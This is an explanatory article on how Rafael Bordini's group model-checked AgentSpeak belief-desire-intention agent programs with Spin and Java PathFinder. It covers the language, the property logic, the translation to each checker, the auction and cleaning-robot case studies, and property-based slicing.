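# Rafael Bordini's model checking of AgentSpeak programs

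## What is an AgentSpeak program, and what can a model checker ask about it?

AgentSpeak is a programming language for software agents, which are programs that perceive an environment, pursue goals in it and act on it for long stretches without instructions. Anand Rao introduced the language in 1996 as AgentSpeak(L). Between 2003 and 2006, five researchers built tools that automatically check AgentSpeak programs against stated requirements. Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Carmen Pardavila and Michael Wooldridge began the work together at the University of Liverpool, and Willem Visser was at the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Model checking agentspeak* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) gave the first account of the method. The researchers wanted to check the agent program itself. Developers usually checked an abstract model of a system,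 but *Model Checking Rational Agents* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) points out that a programmer who then coded the system could still introduce errors that were not in the model. The researchers had in mind uses where people need to depend on the software, including air-traffic control, autonomous spacecraft, health care and industrial plants.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

AgentSpeak belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family of agent designs. A BDI agent acts on explicit beliefs about the world, goals it wants to reach, and plans it has committed to. The idea goes back to philosophical work on practical reasoning, but AgentSpeak's practical ancestor is the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. An agent under time pressure may not be able to do the computation needed to plan from first principles, so their system runs plans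 that a programmer wrote in advance, and the agent chooses among them as circumstances change. Rao reduced this scheme to AgentSpeak, a small logic-based language.

Two plans for an agent that goes to concerts show most of the language. They come from Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP*, where CASP ("Checking AgentSpeak Programs") is the name of the team's toolkit. The first plan responds to news of a concert:

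```
+concert(A,V) : likes(A)
    <- !book_tickets(A,V).
```

The second takes up the goal that the first one creates:

```
+!book_tickets(A,V) : not(busy(phone))
    <- call(V); ...; !choose_seats(A,V).
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so A stands for any artist and V for any venue. Each plan has three parts. The triggering event, before the colon, is the change that can set the plan off. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body, after the arrow, is a sequence of steps. When the agent learns that artist A will play at venue V, the first plan has it adopt the goal of booking tickets if it likes A. When the agent adopts that goal and the phone is not busy, the second plan has it call the venue, go through some booking procedure (the dots) and then adopt the goal of choosing seats.

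The agent keeps its beliefs in a belief base, a set of facts without variables such as likes(a1) or concert(a1,v1). A plus sign in a trigger marks the arrival of a belief or goal, and a minus sign marks its removal. An exclamation mark introduces an achievement goal, a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about. A question mark introduces a test goal, which looks something up. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, use a slightly longer version of the second plan whose body starts with ?phone_number(V,N). That step finds the venue's number in the belief base and binds it to N, so that the agent can then execute call(N). Steps such as call are basic actions, which the agent can perform directly on its environment. A body may also add or delete beliefs, which serve as the agent's notes to itself.

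### One turn of the reasoning cycle

An AgentSpeak interpreter runs a program by repeating a fixed cycle. The later definitions of desire and intention depend on the details of this cycle, especially on two data structures. The set of events, E, holds changes the agent has not yet dealt with. The set of intentions, I, holds the work in progress. Each intention is a stack of partly executed plans, with the running plan on top and the plans waiting for it underneath.

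In Vieira and colleagues' version, the agent begins a turn by processing one incoming message. It then selects one event from E and collects the relevant plans, those whose trigger matches the event. It keeps the applicable plans, those whose context follows from its current beliefs, then chooses one and adds it to the set of intentions. Next, the agent selects one intention, which need not be the one it has just changed, and executes a single step of the plan on top. Finally, it removes anything that has finished. The programmer supplies the functions that select the event, the plan and the intention, so two agents with identical plans can have different priorities.

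Suppose the agent believes likes(a1) and sees a poster for a concert by a1 at v1. The agent adds the belief concert(a1,v1) to its belief base and an event to E. This event came from perception, so it belongs to no existing intention. When the agent picks the first plan to handle it, that plan starts a new stack. The plan's only step is !book_tickets(a1,v1).

When the interpreter executes an achievement goal, it creates a new event for the goal, attaches the whole intention to that event, and removes the intention from I. The intention is now suspended, so nothing further in it can run until the agent has found a plan for the goal. In a later turn, the agent selects the event. If the phone is free, it chooses the second plan, puts it on top of the suspended stack, and returns the stack to I. The goal stays in the body of the plan below until the plan on top has finished. The interpreter then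 removes the goal and continues with the next step.

All this makes even a short program's behavior hard to predict. Events may arrive while a stack is suspended, beliefs may change after an agent chooses a plan but before it finishes, and execution may alternate between several intentions. When several agents share an environment, the order in which they act also varies.

### Model checking, testing and proof

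Model checking can examine all of these orders. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) defines the problem as deciding whether a finite graph of states satisfies a formula of temporal logic. A model checker searches the graph exhaustively. If the formula fails, most checkers print a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the formula by reaching a bad state or by repeating a loop forever. Some engineers use model checking only for these counterexamples.

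In the older, deductive approach, one writes a logical formula that describes the program exactly and then proves that the required property follows from it. This can cover programs with infinitely many possible runs. But people had to build the proofs largely by hand, and Clarke and colleagues report that the method worked for small programs and did not scale to large ones. Model checking is automated but, at least in its basic form, does not cover the infinite case.

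Testing takes less effort than either, but it covers only the runs that testers think to try or happen to hit. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe a NASA example in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The Remote Agent was an autonomous controller for the Deep Space 1 probe. In 1997, while the software was still in development, the team analysed one part of it with Spin, a widely used model checker, and found five errors. In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe in flight and froze within a day because two concurrent tasks were each waiting for the other. This fault had the same form as one of the five errors but was in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed it because it occurred only under an unlikely coincidence of timing.

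The same case shows why one would want to check programs directly. The team took about twelve person-weeks to build the model for Spin and roughly one week to check it. They reduced some 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Spin's input language, mostly by informal judgment, and concede that the model may have left out errors that were in the original. Visser, who was on that team, went on to build an automatic translator for AgentSpeak with Bordini's group, which removes the need for those twelve weeks of modelling. The user then has to trust the translator instead of the person who wrote the model, which is an improvement if many programs go through the same translator, because its faults are then more likely to be noticed.

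A system with *n* concurrent parts, each of which can be in *m* states, may have as many as *mⁿ* states. Researchers call this state explosion, and it limits every model checker because the search is exhaustive.

Users state the properties in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes a single run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A formula counts as true of the system if it is true of every run. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

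- □φ, "always φ": φ holds in this state and every later one.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds in this state or some later one.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before it.

The "always" operator (□) can express safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never calls a venue while the phone is busy. The "eventually" operator (◇) can express liveness properties, which say that something good happens at some point, for example that the agent eventually calls. The combination □(φ ⇒ ◇ψ) is very common in practice and means that whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later. Standard LTL also has a "next" operator, which refers to the state immediately after the present one.

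### When an agent believes, desires or intends something

LTL by itself cannot express beliefs or intentions. A user might want to require that the agent never intends to book tickets for an artist it dislikes, but for most software such a requirement has no definite meaning. Vieira and colleagues discuss this problem for the languages agents use to exchange messages. These languages define a message's meaning by what the sender believes and wants. If the sender is an old database with an agent interface wrapped around it, nobody can say when it believes anything, so nobody can verify that it uses the messages correctly.

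This difficulty can be solved for AgentSpeak because the language already has structures that play these roles. In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages* (2004), Bordini and Moreira defined belief, desire and intention in terms of the interpreter's state. They did this for a theoretical purpose, to find out which of nine principles of rational agency AgentSpeak satisfies. Rao and Georgeff had derived these principles from the philosopher Michael Bratman's "asymmetry thesis" (roughly, that it is irrational to intend something while believing it will not happen, but not irrational to intend it without believing that it will). *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, a 2006 overview of the project by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, adopted the definitions for checking programs.

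Write bs for the agent's belief base, and I and E for its intentions and events as above. An event is a pair ⟨te, i⟩ of a trigger te and the intention i that produced it, with the empty intention T if the event came from outside. The notation i[p] means an intention with plan p on top of the stack i. An auxiliary function, agls, collects the achievement goals that triggered the plans in a stack:

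```
agls(T)    = {}
agls(i[p]) = {at} ∪ agls(i)   if the trigger of p is +!at
agls(i[p]) = agls(i)          otherwise
```

The three definitions are then:

```
BEL(φ)     ≡  φ ∈ bs
INTEND(φ)  ≡  φ ∈ agls(i) for some i in I,
              or φ ∈ agls(i) for some ⟨te, i⟩ in E
DES(φ)     ≡  ⟨+!φ, i⟩ ∈ E for some i,
              or INTEND(φ)
```

An agent believes exactly what is in its belief base. Bordini and Moreira assume a closed world, so the agent takes anything missing from the base to be false and cannot be undecided. An agent that has never checked the phone believes that the phone is free, and can use a plan whose context is not(busy(phone)).

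The second clause of INTEND covers suspended intentions, which are no longer in I and are stored only in events. DES covers everything in INTEND plus the goals that are still waiting for a plan, so every intention is also a desire. Philosophers and BDI theorists usually allow desires to conflict and reserve the word "goal" for a consistent subset of them, whereas in AgentSpeak an agent's goals are assumed to be consistent.

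The concert agent passes through all of these conditions. Here P1 and P2 are the two plans, P3 is some plan for choosing seats, and the arguments a1 and v1 are omitted.

| What has just happened | I | E | Desired | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the poster | empty | +concert, with T | nothing | nothing |
| P1 executes !book_tickets | empty | +!book_tickets, with [P1] | book_tickets | nothing |
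| The agent chooses P2 | [P1, P2] | empty | book_tickets | book_tickets |
| P2 reaches !choose_seats | empty | +!choose_seats, with [P1, P2] | book_tickets, choose_seats | book_tickets |
| The agent chooses P3 | [P1, P2, P3] | empty | book_tickets, choose_seats | book_tickets, choose_seats |
| P3 finishes | empty | empty | nothing | nothing |

In the second row the agent already has a stack of plans, but P1 started because of a new belief, so agls returns no goal from it and booking tickets is only a desire. It becomes an intention in the third row, when the agent commits itself to a way of doing it. In the fourth row the set I is empty again, so without the clause about suspended intentions, the agent would count as having given up on the tickets just as it was about to choose the seats. In the last row P3 has finished, so the interpreter removes !choose_seats from P2. That finishes P2,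 and the rest of the stack unwinds in the same way. Both goals disappear because the plans for them ran to the end. The definitions don't require the agent to believe at that point that it has tickets.

The definitions in the second and third rows leave a small gap between them. In the nine-step cycle of Vieira and colleagues, the agent removes an event from E when it selects it, but the chosen plan reaches I only several steps later. Taken literally, the definitions imply that the agent neither desires nor intends to book tickets in the meantime. The gap is harmless in the Spin version of the tools because Bordini and colleagues divide the cycle into four indivisible steps: revising beliefs, checking messages, selecting an event together with a plan for it, and executing one step of an intention. Spin interleaves these steps across agents in every possible order but never interrupts a step.

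If busy(phone) is in the belief base when the agent takes up the booking goal, P2 is not applicable. In the basic semantics, the interpreter then discards the event and its suspended stack, so the desire disappears without ever having become an intention. Bordini later developed Jason, a practical AgentSpeak interpreter, with Jomi Hübner. In Jason, the failure instead raises its own event, for which the programmer can write a recovery plan, as Bordini and Hübner explain in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*. They also had to widen the definition of intention, because an intention in Jason may be suspended while the agent waits to learn whether an action has succeeded. The definitions are therefore specific to one interpreter and need updating when it changes.

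### The property language

Users state requirements in a language that combines these notions with LTL. This language is a cut-down version of LORA, Wooldridge's Logic of Rational Agents. In the table, *l* is an agent's label, *at* is a fact such as likes(a1), and *a* is an action such as call(v1).

| Formula | Test on the program's data |
|---|---|
| *at* | Is *at* among the facts that the environment currently offers for perception? |
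| (Bel *l at*) | Is *at* in the belief base of *l*? |
| (Int *l at*) | Did *at* trigger a plan in some stack of *l*, running or suspended? |
| (Des *l at*) | As for Int, or is *at* an achievement goal waiting among the events of *l*? |
| (Does *l a*) | Is *a*, at the request of *l*, the next action that the environment will execute? |

Users may also include any Boolean expression from the model checker's input language, and may state that some agent or every agent believes, desires or intends a given fact. Because the list of agents is fixed and finite, these statements are shorthand for longer ones without quantifiers. Users can combine formulas with "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually", "until" and "release", the dual of "until".

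Before a check starts, the tools replace each Bel, Des, Int and Does with code that performs the test in the right-hand column. The result is an ordinary LTL formula about the values of variables, which a checker can process without built-in support for intentions. Bordini and colleagues chose this approach so that they could use existing LTL checkers, which had more than a decade of engineering behind them, instead of building another from scratch. It also let them preserve the distinction between a plain fact and a belief. The formula busy(phone) concerns the simulated world, while (Bel i busy(phone)) concerns what agent i has recorded about it, and a property can be written to check whether the two ever differ.

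The property language's simplicity also explains most of what it cannot express. Bel, Des and Int apply only to single facts without variables. One can write that an agent believes one thing and believes another, but not that it believes a disjunction, or that one agent believes something about another agent's intentions. A requirement about all artists needs a separate formula for each artist. The language omits "next" because Spin's automatic translation covers LTL without it, and when several agents take turns, the next state will often be another agent's move anyway. Because LTL formulas apply to every run, they cannot express that a certain outcome always remains possible. Branching-time logics can, and Clarke and colleagues give the example of a system that can always be restarted.

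The 2003 CASP paper offers two sample properties for the concert agent, here called i:

```
□((Des i book_tickets(a1,v1)) ⇒ (Bel i likes(a1)))
□((Int i book_tickets(a1,v1)) ⇒ ◇(Does i call(v1)))
```

The first property requires that the agent wants tickets only for an artist it likes. It can fail even though, of the two plans, only P1 creates the booking goal and P1 has likes(A) as its context. The agent checks the context only once, when it chooses the plan, so the property fails if the agent stops liking a1 halfway through the booking. It also fails if the agent accepts another agent's request to book tickets, because an accepted request puts the goal straight into E and bypasses P1.

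The second property looks even safer, as calling the venue is the first thing P2 does. Under the definitions above it is false for any ordinary run in which the booking succeeds. "Always" covers every state, including those in which the call is over and the agent is still choosing seats. In those states the agent still intends to book tickets, as the fourth row of the earlier table shows, and unless something makes it start again there is no further call to come. Bordini and colleagues present the formula only as something one can express, so this is not an error in a reported result. A user who meant that an agent which ever intends to book will at some time call should write

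```
◇(Int i book_tickets(a1,v1)) ⇒ ◇(Does i call(v1))
```

and a model checker given the original formula would have produced a run, with the phone call behind it and the seats still open, to show why.

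## How is an AgentSpeak program translated for a model checker?

CASP translates AgentSpeak programs into either a model in Promela, Spin's input language, or a Java program for Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that works directly on compiled Java. The user supplies the source code and a label for each agent, some size limits and the properties to check. In both cases the output is a small AgentSpeak interpreter with the agents' plans built into it. Spin and JPF don't support plans or goals directly, so they search the states of this interpreter.

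### Making the program finite

An exhaustive search is sure to finish only if the system has finitely many states, and ordinary AgentSpeak doesn't guarantee that. Events can arrive faster than an agent handles them, and a plan can keep calling itself, which makes its stack grow without limit. Bordini and colleagues therefore began in 2003 by defining AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of the language whose programs always have finitely many states.

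One restriction in AgentSpeak(F) is that terms, the arguments inside a fact, must be constants or variables. A programmer may write location(r7,c3) but not location(r7,point(3,5)). If terms could nest, a program could keep creating new facts forever, whereas a fixed set of constants and predicates yields a finite number. Arithmetic also allows endless new facts, because a counter can always reach a new number. The tools support arithmetic anyway and leave the programmer to keep the model finite.

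AgentSpeak(F) also bans triggering events that contain variables without a value. Programmers often use such a variable to get an answer back from a goal. For example, the concert agent might adopt the goal !find_number(v1,N) so that N holds a phone number when the goal is finished. In AgentSpeak(F), the plan for the goal has to store the number as a belief, which the calling plan then looks up with a test goal. Bordini and colleagues wrote in 2004 that this ban applied only to the Spin version, but their 2006 overview lists it for the whole toolset.

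The remaining restrictions are nine numerical limits that the user sets. A program could calculate three of them from the source code: the number of arguments in a fact, conditions in a context and variables in a plan. The other six limit how many beliefs an agent can hold at once at run time, how many of those beliefs can share a predicate, and how many events, plan instances, requested actions and messages can be outstanding.

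These six are harder to choose. The limit on plan instances, for example, counts them across all stacks, so the user has to judge how eventful the environment will be. When the concert agent is choosing its seats, its stack holds three plan instances, so a limit of three seems enough for one booking, ignoring the steps omitted with dots in the booking plan. If a second concert comes up before that booking is complete, the agent starts another stack and needs a fourth instance.

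If an agent exceeds a limit, an assertion in the Promela code fails and the verification stops. This is much better than discarding the excess, which would remove some of the agent's behaviour from the search without warning. If the search runs to completion, the limits were high enough for the modelled system.

### The Promela model

Promela has no strings, so the translator assigns an integer to every predicate, action and constant. The fact likes(a1) might become the numbers 4 and 9. The translator stores most of the agent's data in channels, which Promela provides for passing messages between processes but which also work as lists. The team that modelled the Remote Agent had already used channels this way.

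| Structure | Contents | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|
| b | The agent's beliefs | Beliefs held at once |
| p | Facts that the environment offers for perception | Same as b |
| m | Messages, each with its sender and type | Messages waiting |
| e | Events, each with the number of the plan instance that produced it, if any | Events waiting |
| i | Numbers of the plan instances that are ready to run | Plan instances |
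| i_data | An array with the details of every plan instance | Plan instances |
| a | Requested actions, each with the agent's label | Actions waiting |

Every agent has its own copy of these structures except p and a, which all agents share and which connect them to the environment.

At the start of its turn, an agent takes the first message from m, and a trust function determines whether the agent accepts it. The agent then revises its beliefs with two loops. One adds to b every fact in p that isn't there yet, and the other removes beliefs that are no longer in p. Both loops create an event for each change. As described, the second loop would also delete beliefs that never came from perception, such as the concert agent's likes(a1), and Bordini and colleagues' 2006 overview doesn't explain how the code avoids this. A later toolkit, described in *Model checking agent programming languages*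 (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), solves the problem by labelling each belief with its source.

Next the agent takes the first event from e and tries its plans one after another. For each plan, the code compares the trigger with the event, then checks the context using nested loops that search the beliefs with the right predicates for a combination that fits. If a plan is applicable, the code writes a new entry in i_data. The entry records the plan, the event that triggered it, the values of its variables, the number of the plan instance that posted the event, and a formula counter that points to the next step of the body. If no plan is applicable, the event is lost.

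Finally, the agent executes one step of one intention. The translator turns each plan body into a Promela procedure, and each call runs only the step that the formula counter points to. A basic action is added to `a` with the agent's label. Adding or deleting a belief changes `b` and creates an event. A test goal searches `b` and saves any values it finds to `i_data`. After any of these steps, the procedure advances the counter and puts the instance's number at the back of `i` so that the instance can run again.

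### One goal from suspension to resumption

An achievement goal works differently, because the plan that posts it has to wait. Two plans for a Mars rover, which Bordini and colleagues use as an example, show how the model handles this (the variable names here are shorter):

```
+green_patch(R) : not(battery_charge(low))
    <- ?location(R,C); !traverse(C); !examine(R).

+!traverse(C) : safe_path(C)
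    <- move_towards(C).
```

When the rover notices a green patch on a rock and its battery isn't low, it looks up where the rock is, travels there and examines it. G is the first plan and T is the second. In this example, the rover sees a patch on rock r7, already believes location(r7,c3) and safe_path(c3), and has nothing else to do. The table shows the contents of the three main structures after each step.

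| Turn | What happens | e | i | i_data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rover perceives the patch | +green_patch(r7) | empty | empty |
| 1 | It chooses G | empty | 0 | 0: G, at step 1 |
| 1 | G looks up the location | empty | 0 | 0: G, at step 2 |
| 2 | G posts !traverse(c3) | +!traverse(c3), from 0 | empty | 0: G, waiting |
| 3 | The rover chooses T | empty | 1 | 0: G, waiting; 1: T, at step 1, from 0 |
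| 3 | T requests the move and ends | empty | 0 | 0: G, at step 3 |
| 4 | G posts !examine(r7) | +!examine(r7), from 0 | empty | 0: G, waiting |

In turn 2, G posts its goal as an event marked with G's number, 0, and does not put that number back in i. This omission alone suspends G. The details of G are still in i_data, but the scheduler reads only i and so can't reach them. When the rover chooses T, it copies the 0 from the event into T's entry. After its last step, T's procedure checks for such a number, finds the 0 and puts it back in i, which lets G continue. The model therefore stores a stack of plans only as a chain of numbers, each pointing to the plan underneath, rather than as a single object.

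The 2006 overview is inconsistent about the formula counter. Its text says that the counter does not advance when a plan posts an achievement goal, but then G would resume at !traverse(c3) and post it again. Its diagram shows the counter advancing after every step, with an exception only for putting the number back in i. The table follows the diagram because G has to move past the goal.

T also ends as soon as it has requested the move, which isn't the same as the rover having moved. The action is still waiting in a for the environment to execute it. Spin will consider runs in which the rover has already started on !examine(r7) before its wheels turn, and a programmer who overlooked this possibility may get a surprising counterexample. (Jason avoids this by waiting for the outcome of an action.)

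### Default choices and interleaving

The theory of AgentSpeak leaves several choices to the programmer, and the translator fills them in with simple defaults:

- The agent handles events in the order in which they arrive.
- It uses the first applicable plan in source-code order.
- It rotates through its intentions, executing one step of each.
- It trusts other agents completely, both when they pass on information and when they ask it to adopt a goal.

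The order of plans in the source file can change an agent's behaviour. A plan whose context is simply "true" is a useful fallback when listed last for an event, but listing it first would prevent the agent from using the others. To change the order of events or intentions, users fill in two procedures, SelectEvent and SelectIntention, which run just before each selection and are empty by default. Users can also replace the trust functions and the belief revision code.

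Spin does not try alternatives to these choices. A property that holds when an agent rotates through its intentions may fail for the same plans under an interpreter that finishes one intention before starting the next. Anyone who relies on the result has to run the agents with the same selection functions as the model.

Spin varies the timing between agents by trying every order in which they can take the four indivisible steps of a turn (Promela's *atomic* sequences). Two agents that each complete one turn can interleave their steps in 70 ways, and three agents in 34,650, not counting the environment's moves. Many of these orders lead to the same state, which Spin needs to explore only once.

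The translation splits each turn into steps so that the search covers agents that run at different speeds. One agent may complete several turns while another has perceived something but not yet chosen a plan for it, and the world may have changed by the time the slower agent acts. If whole turns were atomic, there would be only two orders for two agents and six for three, but the search would miss problems that arise in the middle of a turn. Splitting the steps further would make the search more detailed but worsen the state explosion.

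### The Java version

The Java translator follows the same design but produces a much simpler model. A plan instance is an object, and an intention is an actual stack of these objects. Matching an event to a plan takes less code, and the plans form a proper library, whereas the Promela version needs a long, awkward series of tests. Java's standard data structures grow as needed, so the user doesn't have to set most of the limits. The system still has to be finite in practice. If an agent's stack grows without end, the Promela model stops at a failed assertion, but JPF may keep searching until it runs out of memory.

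JPF is a Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java code, and it runs on top of an ordinary one. Dennis, Farwer and colleagues explain in *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (2008) that JPF saves points in the execution, then returns to them to try alternatives, such as letting a different thread run next. If it finds an error, it reports the steps that led there. An earlier version translated Java into Promela for Spin, but the version Bordini's group used works directly on the compiled code, so it can handle programs that depend heavily on Java's libraries.

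This is also why JPF is slower. To record a belief, the Promela model writes a few integers to a channel. The Java model creates objects and calls library methods, and JPF has to process all the low-level instructions involved. In one of the team's tests, JPF took almost nineteen hours on a check that Spin finished in about a minute.

The team nevertheless considered Java the more practical target. Bordini and colleagues observed in 2003 that most people who implemented multi-agent systems already used Java, and that the Java model was clearer and easier to extend. Its users don't need to learn Promela. Agents written for Jason can also call existing Java code, and a checker for Java could in principle verify that code together with the agents. These advantages matter only if JPF can finish the search, which the team hoped to speed up by building some of the model's classes into JPF.

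Jason is written in Java, but the team translated AgentSpeak programs instead of running the whole interpreter inside JPF. According to Dennis and colleagues, running the interpreter would take far too much time and memory, partly because it contains code irrelevant to the check, such as the code for parsing programs. It would also give the user no straightforward way to refer to an agent's beliefs and goals.

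JPF also doesn't assume that Java divides processor time fairly, so it will examine runs in which one agent executes forever and the others never get a turn. Such a run can refute a claim that another agent will eventually do something, even if that agent's program is correct. Dennis and colleagues found this problem in later work and dealt with it by making agents sleep when they have nothing left to do.

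### The environment model

The user must write the agents' environment by hand because neither translator can produce it. It is a process called Environment in the Promela version and a class in the Java version. It has to supply the initial facts, execute the actions that agents request, and update what they can perceive. In the Promela version, the environment starts first and fills p before the model creates the agents. The environment may contain random choices, such as whether an action succeeds, and the model checker explores every outcome.

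The team's papers differ on what each agent can perceive. In the 2004 article, every agent has its own percepts, so its information about the world can be incomplete or mistaken. The 2006 overview describes a single list, p, which all agents read. With a shared list, perception alone can leave an agent's information out of date, but it can't give two agents different views of the same moment. To check how a rover handles a faulty sensor, users would have to build the fault into the environment in some other way.

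The user still has to write the environment by hand, which is some of the manual modelling that the translators were meant to remove. This is less work than modelling the agents as well, but it takes the same judgment about what to leave out, and the model checker can't detect a bad omission. For example, the concert agent drops its booking if the phone is busy when it takes up the goal. If the user's environment never makes the phone busy, neither Spin nor JPF will find a run where this happens.

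## What did the case studies find, and what did they cost to run?

Bordini's group tried the tools on three small systems: an auction, a pair of cleaning robots and a Mars rover. The auction was a demonstration, and the team reported no errors from it. In the robot study, the team found two programming mistakes and one mistaken requirement, and compared Spin's speed directly with JPF's. The team used the rover to test slicing, which shrinks a program before the search begins.

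### An auction with an alliance

The environment announces ten auctions and names the highest bidder as the winner of each. Agent ag1 always bids 6. Agent ag2 normally bids 4 and ag3 normally bids 3, so neither alone can beat ag1. If ag3 has won nothing after T auctions, where T is a threshold stored in its belief base, it sends ag2 a message proposing an alliance. Once ag2 agrees, it bids 0 and ag3 bids 7 on behalf of both.

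Bordini and colleagues used Spin and JPF to verify several properties of this system, including these three:

- If ag3 does not believe it has won and wants an alliance with ag2, it will at some point intend to form one.
- At some point, ag2 and ag3 both believe that they have an alliance.
- Whenever they both believe this, ag3 goes on to win.

Under the tools' definitions, an agent intends a goal only after choosing a plan for it, so the first property amounts to a check that ag3 always finds a usable plan for making an alliance. The other two depend on timing as well as on 7 being a higher bid than 6, because the two agents have to exchange messages while the auctions continue, and each agent reads only one message per turn. The checkers confirmed that the alliance forms in time whatever order the agents act in. This result depends on T, since no auctions would be left to win if ag3 waited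 until the tenth to propose an alliance.

The team gave no running times for the auction and said only that JPF did not scale as well as Spin. Fisher later returned to the subject with two other colleagues in *Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust* (Webster, Dennis and Fisher, 2009). They checked a basic auction and then added coalitions and trust between the bidders.

### Two cleaning robots

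The robots work on a 5 by 5 grid with two pieces of garbage in random places. Robot r1 searches the grid slot by slot. When r1 finds a piece, it takes the piece to r2, which stands by an incinerator at position (2,2), and then goes back to where it left off. r1's arm may fail up to twice to pick up a piece, but the third attempt always works. The environment model does not fix where the garbage is or when the arm fails, and the model checker tries every combination.

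Robot r2 has a single plan, which burns any garbage it perceives in its slot. Robot r1 has nine plans, of which these two start everything else:

```
+pos(r1,X,Y) : checking(slots) & not(garbage(r1))
    <- next(slot).

+garbage(r1) : checking(slots)
    <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).
```

Here garbage(r1) means r1's slot contains garbage, and checking(slots) is a note r1 keeps in its belief base while searching. If the slot is clean, r1 moves to the next one. If not, it records its position, deletes the note and delivers the garbage. It then returns, restores the note and resumes the search.

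In an earlier version, the garbage plan had no context, so r1 reacted to garbage even when it wasn't searching. Bordini and colleagues found that r1 behaved inconsistently if it passed a dirty slot on its way to r2 or back. This happened because, under that code, r1 would start a second delivery in the middle of the first and record a second position to return to. The problem only arises if one piece of garbage lies on the route between another piece and r2. The model checker had to cover that layout, which a tester might never try.

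The other mistake was that r1's search took it through r2's slot, where garbage r1 had already delivered might still be waiting for the incinerator. The team corrected this by making next(slot) skip r2's slot. Since next(slot) is a basic action, which the environment model carries out, the correction was in the handwritten environment and not in r1's plans. A real robot running the same plans would avoid the mistake only if its version of next(slot) also skipped r2's slot.

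The mistaken requirement was the first of six properties that the team wrote for the robots:

```
□((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) ⇒ ◇garbage(r2))
```

This property requires that whenever r1 believes there is garbage in its slot, there will eventually be garbage in r2's slot. It can fail, although it seems to describe r1's job and the team expected it to hold. Suppose r1 has dropped the last piece of garbage at the incinerator and is still there. The two robots are in the same slot, so r1 believes there is garbage in its own slot. After r2 burns the piece, r1 holds this now false belief until it next updates its beliefs, and no more garbage will ever arrive at r2.

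The robots have done their job in this run, so the formula needs fixing. Limiting it to states in which r1 is away from r2 would not be enough, because r1 may leave while its belief is still out of date. Adding (Bel r1 checking(slots)) to the condition would be better. That rules out the run above, because r1 restores checking(slots) only after returning to its search position and updating its beliefs there.

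Both checkers verified the other five properties. One is that whenever r1 performs next(slot), it is not in r2's slot and believes that it is searching. Another, number 4 in the team's list, is that at some point r1 intends to continue its search and already believes checking(slots). Both conditions hold only briefly, after r1 has restored that belief and before the plan for continuing the search ends.

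### Spin and JPF compared

The team published measurements for property 4:

| Garbage | Measure | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | States | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Random positions | Memory | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Random positions | Time | 65.78 seconds | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Fixed at (1,1) and (3,3) | Time | 5.25 seconds | 76.63 seconds |

With random positions, JPF took about a thousand times as long as Spin, although it recorded fewer states. JPF averaged almost 0.3 seconds per state, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for Spin, which has no low-level Java instructions to process.

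The gap was much smaller with fixed positions, where JPF took only about fifteen times as long as Spin. Two pieces of garbage can occupy different slots of a 25-slot grid in 300 ways. Checking all these layouts instead of one multiplied Spin's time by about 13 and JPF's by nearly 900. Spin's time probably grew less than the number of layouts because many layouts lead to the same states once r1 has delivered a piece. The reason JPF's time grew faster than the number of layouts is less clear.

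Bordini and colleagues caution that they used an older version of JPF than was then available. Preliminary experiments also suggested that building some of the model's classes into JPF would make it at least ten times faster. A tenfold speedup would cut the long run to just under two hours, still about a hundred times as long as Spin took.

Even the minute Spin took is a long time for two robots with ten plans between them. A third piece of garbage would raise the number of layouts from 300 to 2,300, and a fourth to 12,650. This is state explosion again, and the environment contributes as much to it as the agents do. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that checking programs directly also makes it worse, because a program usually contains more detail than a design model of the same system.

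### How slicing works

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues responded with property-based slicing in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (2004). Slicing removes the plans that cannot affect the property being checked. They adapted an algorithm that Zhao, Cheng and Ushijima devised for concurrent logic programs, whose clauses have the same structure as AgentSpeak plans. Their version needs the agents' programs, the property, and a summary of the environment that lists which facts each action can change and which can change spontaneously.

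The algorithm first builds a dependence graph, with nodes for the triggers, contexts and steps of all the plans. The edges show what can influence what. A step that posts !g has an edge to the trigger of every plan for g. An action has edges to the changes it can make in the environment, and each of those changes has edges to the triggers that respond to it. One agent can therefore influence another through the environment.

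Next, the algorithm takes each part of the property and finds the nodes that bear on it directly. It marks every plan from whose trigger a path leads to one of these nodes:

| Part of the property | Nodes that bear on it |
|---|---|
| (Bel *l at*) | Steps in *l*'s plans, or changes in the environment, that add or remove *at* |
| (Des *l at*) | Steps in *l*'s plans that post !*at* |
| (Int *l at*) | Triggers of *l*'s plans for *at* |
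| (Does *l a*) | Steps in *l*'s plans that perform *a* |
| *at* alone | Changes in the environment that add or remove *at* |

Finally, it deletes every unmarked plan. If an agent has no plans left, the whole agent can go.

In an abstract example with two agents, the property concerns only whether ag1 desires a goal g2. One of ag1's plans posts g2 and another handles it, yet the algorithm deletes the plan that handles it. This is correct because posting g2 is enough for ag1 to desire it. If the property concerned whether ag1 *intends* g2, the algorithm would keep the plan.

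The plan for g2 can't always be removed, even when the property is only about desire. In the original version of the example, the plan's action can eventually lead, through other plans, to ag1 posting g2 again, so the algorithm marks every plan in the system. Changing a single action in the other agent breaks this chain and allows the plan to be removed.

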